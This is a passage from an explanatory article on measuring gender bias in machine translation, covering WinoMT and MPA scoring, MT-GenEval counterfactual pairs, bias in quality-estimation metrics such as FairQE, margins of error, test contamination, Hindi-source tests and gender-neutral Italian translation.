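- **Occupations without a generally accepted feminine.** Many Italians call a woman doctor *il medico*, although *la medica* exists. Native speakers should decide which forms to accept before anyone sees the results.

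In the 2019 check against native speakers, the software agreed with 87% of their labels on average, and more than 85% for every system and language. The speakers saw whole sentences, so the check covers mistakes in both matching and reading gender. It doesn't cover the output of newer systems.

The software found no gender in 9.4% to 12.8% of sentences for the three decoder-only models of 2026. Manna and colleagues list possible causes, including a missing or badly translated noun, a matching error and a noun that the software couldn't analyse.

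Missing labels do more damage to pairs than to single sentences, because a pair fails if either half has no label. If 12.8% of sentences have none, as with TowerInstruct, and the failures are independent, both halves have a label in only

(1 − 0.128)² = 76%

of pairs. Even a system that used every cue could then score no more than about 76%.

The failures are probably not independent, since a noun like *l'assistente* is unreadable in both halves of a pair. If both halves always failed together, the ceiling would be 87.2%, and if they never did, it would be 74.4%. Assuming the same rate of missing labels in the paired sentences, TowerInstruct's MPA of 36.7% corresponds to between 42% and 49% of the pairs that the software could read. Researchers should therefore publish the share of unreadable pairs and a second MPA that excludes them.

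### Natural sentences instead of templates

Besides its cases with a cue in an earlier sentence, MT-GenEval has a counterfactual set of 300 pairs. To make each pair, people rewrote a Wikipedia passage for the other gender. Currey and colleagues chose passages that mention at least one person whose gender is clear, nobody of a different gender, and no first names. Professional translators translated the original passage, then edited that translation to match the rewritten passage, so the two translations should differ only where gender requires it.

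The scoring rule compares the correct human translation with the one for the other gender and lists the words found only in the second. If the system's translation contains any of these words, the rule marks the translation wrong. This requires no word alignment or grammatical analysis.

For example, the correct Spanish translation of the earlier sentence about a male librarian has *el bibliotecario* and *atropellado* ("run over"), and the incorrect one has *la bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. The words that would reveal an error include *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*, but not lower-case *la*, because it also appears in the correct version, in *la biblioteca* ("the library").

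A pair counts as correct only if both halves are correct. Currey and colleagues adopted this requirement in 2022, three years before MPA, also to reward systems that use the input rather than guess. Their basic research systems got 71.0% of pairs right in German, 63.0% in French and 79.7% in Russian. These scores are much higher than the MPA figures for Italian, but the languages, cues and scoring rules all differ.

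The rule is lenient because a translation that omits the librarian contains no word of the wrong gender and so passes. Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed Explicit Accuracy, which also requires words specific to the right gender. Across eight languages, this lowered the average score of SMaLL-100, a small multilingual model, from 57.9% to 43.8%, and that of NLLB-200 from 66.4% to 57.1%. However, the stricter rule may reject a correct synonym that the human translator didn't use.

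The original rule can also reject a correct translation. If *la* appears only in the human version for the other gender, a translation that uses *la* with an unrelated noun, such as a feminine word for "car", will fail. Compared with human judgments on the sentences with earlier context, the rule had an F-score of 0.83 in Italian and between 0.80 and 0.89 across all eight languages. Currey and colleagues could not validate it on the counterfactual set because the human judges agreed too little on those translations.

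Natural text can reveal problems that templates miss. Three commercial systems translated the masculine passages better than the feminine ones, by 9.6 BLEU points on average and about 9 in Italian. Some of the difference comes from gender errors, but a German speaker who checked the most extreme cases also found differences in parts unrelated to gender. For example, a research system translated "I wanted my mother back" into German as "I took care of my mother", but kept the verb "wanted" when the sentence said "father".

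The disadvantage of natural passages is that they give less control. In one pair, "her", "she" and "nuns" become "his", "he" and "monks", so a success doesn't show which cue the system used. Everyone in a passage has the same gender, so a system isn't penalized for giving everyone the cue's gender. Human writers can also introduce bias, as when one annotator changed "nurse" to "male nurse" to make a passage masculine. Template sentences are better for finding out why a system fails, but natural passages better show how often it fails in ordinary use.

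### Using another model to score the translations

Language models and automatic quality measures could replace the matching software, but they have biases of their own. Many of these measures, called quality estimation models, score a translation without comparing it to a human one. To judge gender, researchers give the measure a masculine and a feminine translation and check whether the correct one scores higher.

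Zaranis and colleagues found that a measure's error rate can fall while its gender bias grows. When the cue was in an earlier sentence, translating that sentence as well cut CometKiwi 22's error rate from 28% to 19%. But the measure had made slightly fewer errors for women than for men, and it now made 6.7 times as many for women.

*FairQE* tests newer measures on MT-GenEval pairs and proposes a correction. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the translation with the correct gender.

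| Method | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 95.0% | 99.2% | 55.3% |
| MetricX 24 L | 34.1% | 97.6% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to find errors | 88.5% | 94.0% | 72.0% |
| FairQE with CometKiwi 22 | 97.3% | 99.7% | 74.0% |

A measure that works well in German can be useless in another language. MetricX 24 L did worse in Arabic than guessing would.

FairQE uses GPT-4.1-mini to find gender cues and write versions of the translation with other genders. A standard measure scores all the versions, and the language model gives the original translation a second score. The final score is

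final = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × standard score

where w = B / (1 + B), and B is larger when the standard measure appears more biased. If the source has a clear cue and the standard measure scores the wrong gender 0.1 higher than the right one, the default settings give B = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and w = 1/3. The language model then contributes a third of the final score.

This improved accuracy in all three languages, but the figures combine men and women, so it's unclear from them whether the remaining errors are evenly divided between the two. Italian was not part of this comparison. When the English left the gender open, CometKiwi 22 scored feminine Italian translations about 2.1% lower than masculine ones, and FairQE reduced the difference to 0.8%. Even a small preference can matter when two translations differ by only a few words.

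For the mechanic test, a model can copy out the Italian words for "mechanic", and a fixed rule can then read the gender from the article or ending. This gives the model's gender associations with mechanics less chance to affect the result than asking it which translation is better, especially if the English it sees omits the pronoun. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* describes this approach, using Claude Sonnet 4 to extract occupation nouns and their articles from Spanish and French translations. The extraction was 95.5% accurate in a check of 100 sentences.

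Researchers would still need to check the scorer's accuracy on masculine and feminine forms separately. If the scorer misclassified 10% of feminine nouns as masculine and made no other errors, a perfect translation system would have an MPA of 90%.

### How large a difference is meaningful

An MPA score is an estimate based on a limited number of pairs. For a score *p* from *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

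1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For TowerInstruct's 36.7% on 1,584 pairs, this gives a margin of about 2.4 points either way. mBART's 38.5% is 1.8 points higher, but the margin for the difference between two independent scores of this size is about 3.4 points. The published totals therefore don't show which model is better.

The two models translated the same sentences, so a paired comparison is more precise. It looks only at the pairs on which they disagree. If mBART alone is right in *b* pairs and TowerInstruct alone is right in *c*, the test statistic is

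z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value above about 2 suggests a real difference. The published scores imply that b − c is about 28, but b + c is unknown. The difference would be clear only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 200 pairs. Their results for each type of occupation show that they disagreed on at least 140, so a clear difference is possible but unlikely.

The next table adds margins of error to those results.

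| Occupations | mBART | TowerInstruct | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 29.3% | 36.4% | −7.1 | ±4.6 |
| Female-dominated | 47.6% | 37.0% | +10.6 | ±4.8 |
| All | 38.5% | 36.7% | +1.8 | ±3.4 |

These margins are too narrow because they treat every pair as independent. The pairs cover only 40 occupations, with about 40 pairs for each, and many sentences are similar. A system that never writes *la meccanica* will fail every pair about a mechanic, so additional mechanic pairs add little information.

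If *m* pairs share each occupation and their results have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 40 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, that factor is 2.2. TowerInstruct's margin rises from 2.4 to 5.2 points, and both differences by type of occupation become unclear. Repeated sentence patterns could widen the margins further.

With the same ρ, 1,584 pairs about 40 occupations provide only as much information as about 320 independent pairs. Adding more sentences about the same occupations could never raise that number above 40 / 0.1 = 400. A test with 400 occupations and four pairs for each would have almost the same number of pairs, but would be equivalent to about 1,230 independent ones. Adding occupations therefore provides much more information than adding sentences about those already in the test.

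Researchers should publish results and compare models occupation by occupation. For the comparison, they can use a randomization test, which *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* uses to compare the quality of translations about men and women. A researcher would swap two models' results at random for whole occupations, repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the difference between the models is at least as large as the real one. If that rarely happens, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

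### Stereotypes from another country

WinoMT labels occupations according to US labour statistics, which may not match the stereotypes in Italian text. This does not affect MPA, because the translations in a pair must be right with both "he" and "she", whichever version is stereotypical. The labels matter when researchers divide the results into male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

Adapting a test to a local setting can take a lot of work. The Basque version of WinoMT matches a list of 78 occupations to figures from the Basque public employment service and changes details such as currencies and emergency numbers. It also corrects grammatical errors, illogical situations and unnatural phrasing that earlier researchers had found in the English sentences. For the mechanic test, a simpler solution is to use the version without a cue, which measures which gender the system defaults to for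 each noun.

### Test sentences in the training data

WinoMT has been public since 2019, so recent language models may have seen its sentences during training. Stanovsky and colleagues warned at the time that developers could easily tune a system to a test of this size. A system can also learn the test's style without seeing its exact sentences.

Lee and colleagues' 2023 results show how this can inflate a score. They trained SMaLL-100 further on 388 handwritten sentences about people in various occupations. Its German accuracy on WinoMT rose from 57.4% to 78.0%, but its Explicit Accuracy on MT-GenEval rose only from 54.7% to 58.7%. The extra training mostly helped with sentences like those in WinoMT, although the tests' different scoring rules may explain part of the gap.

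MT-GenEval is also vulnerable to memorisation, because its original passages come from Wikipedia, which most large models train on. Its pairs offer some protection. The rewritten passages were not in Wikipedia, so a system that had memorised only the original would tend to repeat its gender and fail the pair. But both versions have been public since 2022, so newer systems may have memorised both. The safest approach is to write new sentences, keep some of them private and compare the scores with those on a public test.

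### Cues in other source languages

Most tests start from English, where the cue is usually a pronoun. Hindi pronouns don't show gender, but verbs and some other words do. Singh (2023), in *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted*, introduced two tests of translation from Hindi into English. One of them, WinoMT-Hindi, has 704 sentences. Each mentions two people and shows the gender of one through a verb, adjective or postposition (like an English preposition, but placed after its noun). A program scores each translation by checking whether it contains "he", "him" or "his", or "she" or "her".

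Google Translate was right in 69.0% of the sentences, Microsoft Translator in 57.7%, AWS Translate in 49.9% and IndicTrans, an open system for Indian languages, in 48.9%. Three of the systems scored almost the same on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Singh suggests that this is because the systems have a strong masculine default and because the US labels may not fit Hindi.

The other test puts 1,071 occupations into a sentence meaning "I have known him/her for a long time, my friend works as a …". Hindi verb endings show the gender of both the speaker and the friend, but the English shows only the friend's. The table gives the share of female friends that each system translated as female.

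| System | Speaker is a woman | Speaker is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| Microsoft Translator | 1.0% | 34.0% |
| IndicTrans | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Changing the speaker's gender strongly affected the gender Microsoft Translator gave the friend, although the two are unrelated. A test that varied only the friend's gender would have missed this. IndicTrans had the best score of the four systems on a separate set of sentences with no gender cues, but it almost never used the cues in this test. A system that does well without cues may therefore still fail to use them when they are present. These results are from 2023, and current systems may do better.

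### More than two genders

The mechanic test and MPA have only masculine and feminine cues. Adding a version with "themself" would avoid the plural reading of "they", but it would still have no single correct Italian translation. Manna and colleagues note that researchers have no widely adopted method for measuring bias against non-binary people in translation.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* covers the related case where the English doesn't state anyone's gender and a neutral translation is preferable. Its test set, mGeNTE, uses sentences from the European Parliament and has four target languages, including Italian. When gender is unstated, a good Italian translation of "pensioners" is *le persone pensionate* ("retired people") instead of the masculine *i pensionati*.

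A list of acceptable words would not be enough to score gender-neutral translations. When three professionals wrote neutral versions of the same 200 Italian sentences, their solutions were identical only 13.5% of the time. The researchers instead used GPT-4o as a judge, and it matched human labels for 92% of 1,000 translations. But its task was to distinguish neutral from gendered translations, not masculine from feminine. Results from a closed model are also harder to reproduce, because the company can change or withdraw it.

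The WinoMT software could also mislabel a good neutral translation. *Persona* is grammatically feminine whoever it describes, so a program that looks only at grammar would label *le persone pensionate* as feminine. A test that includes non-binary people needs a separate label for neutral wording and a scorer that can distinguish a word's gender from a person's.
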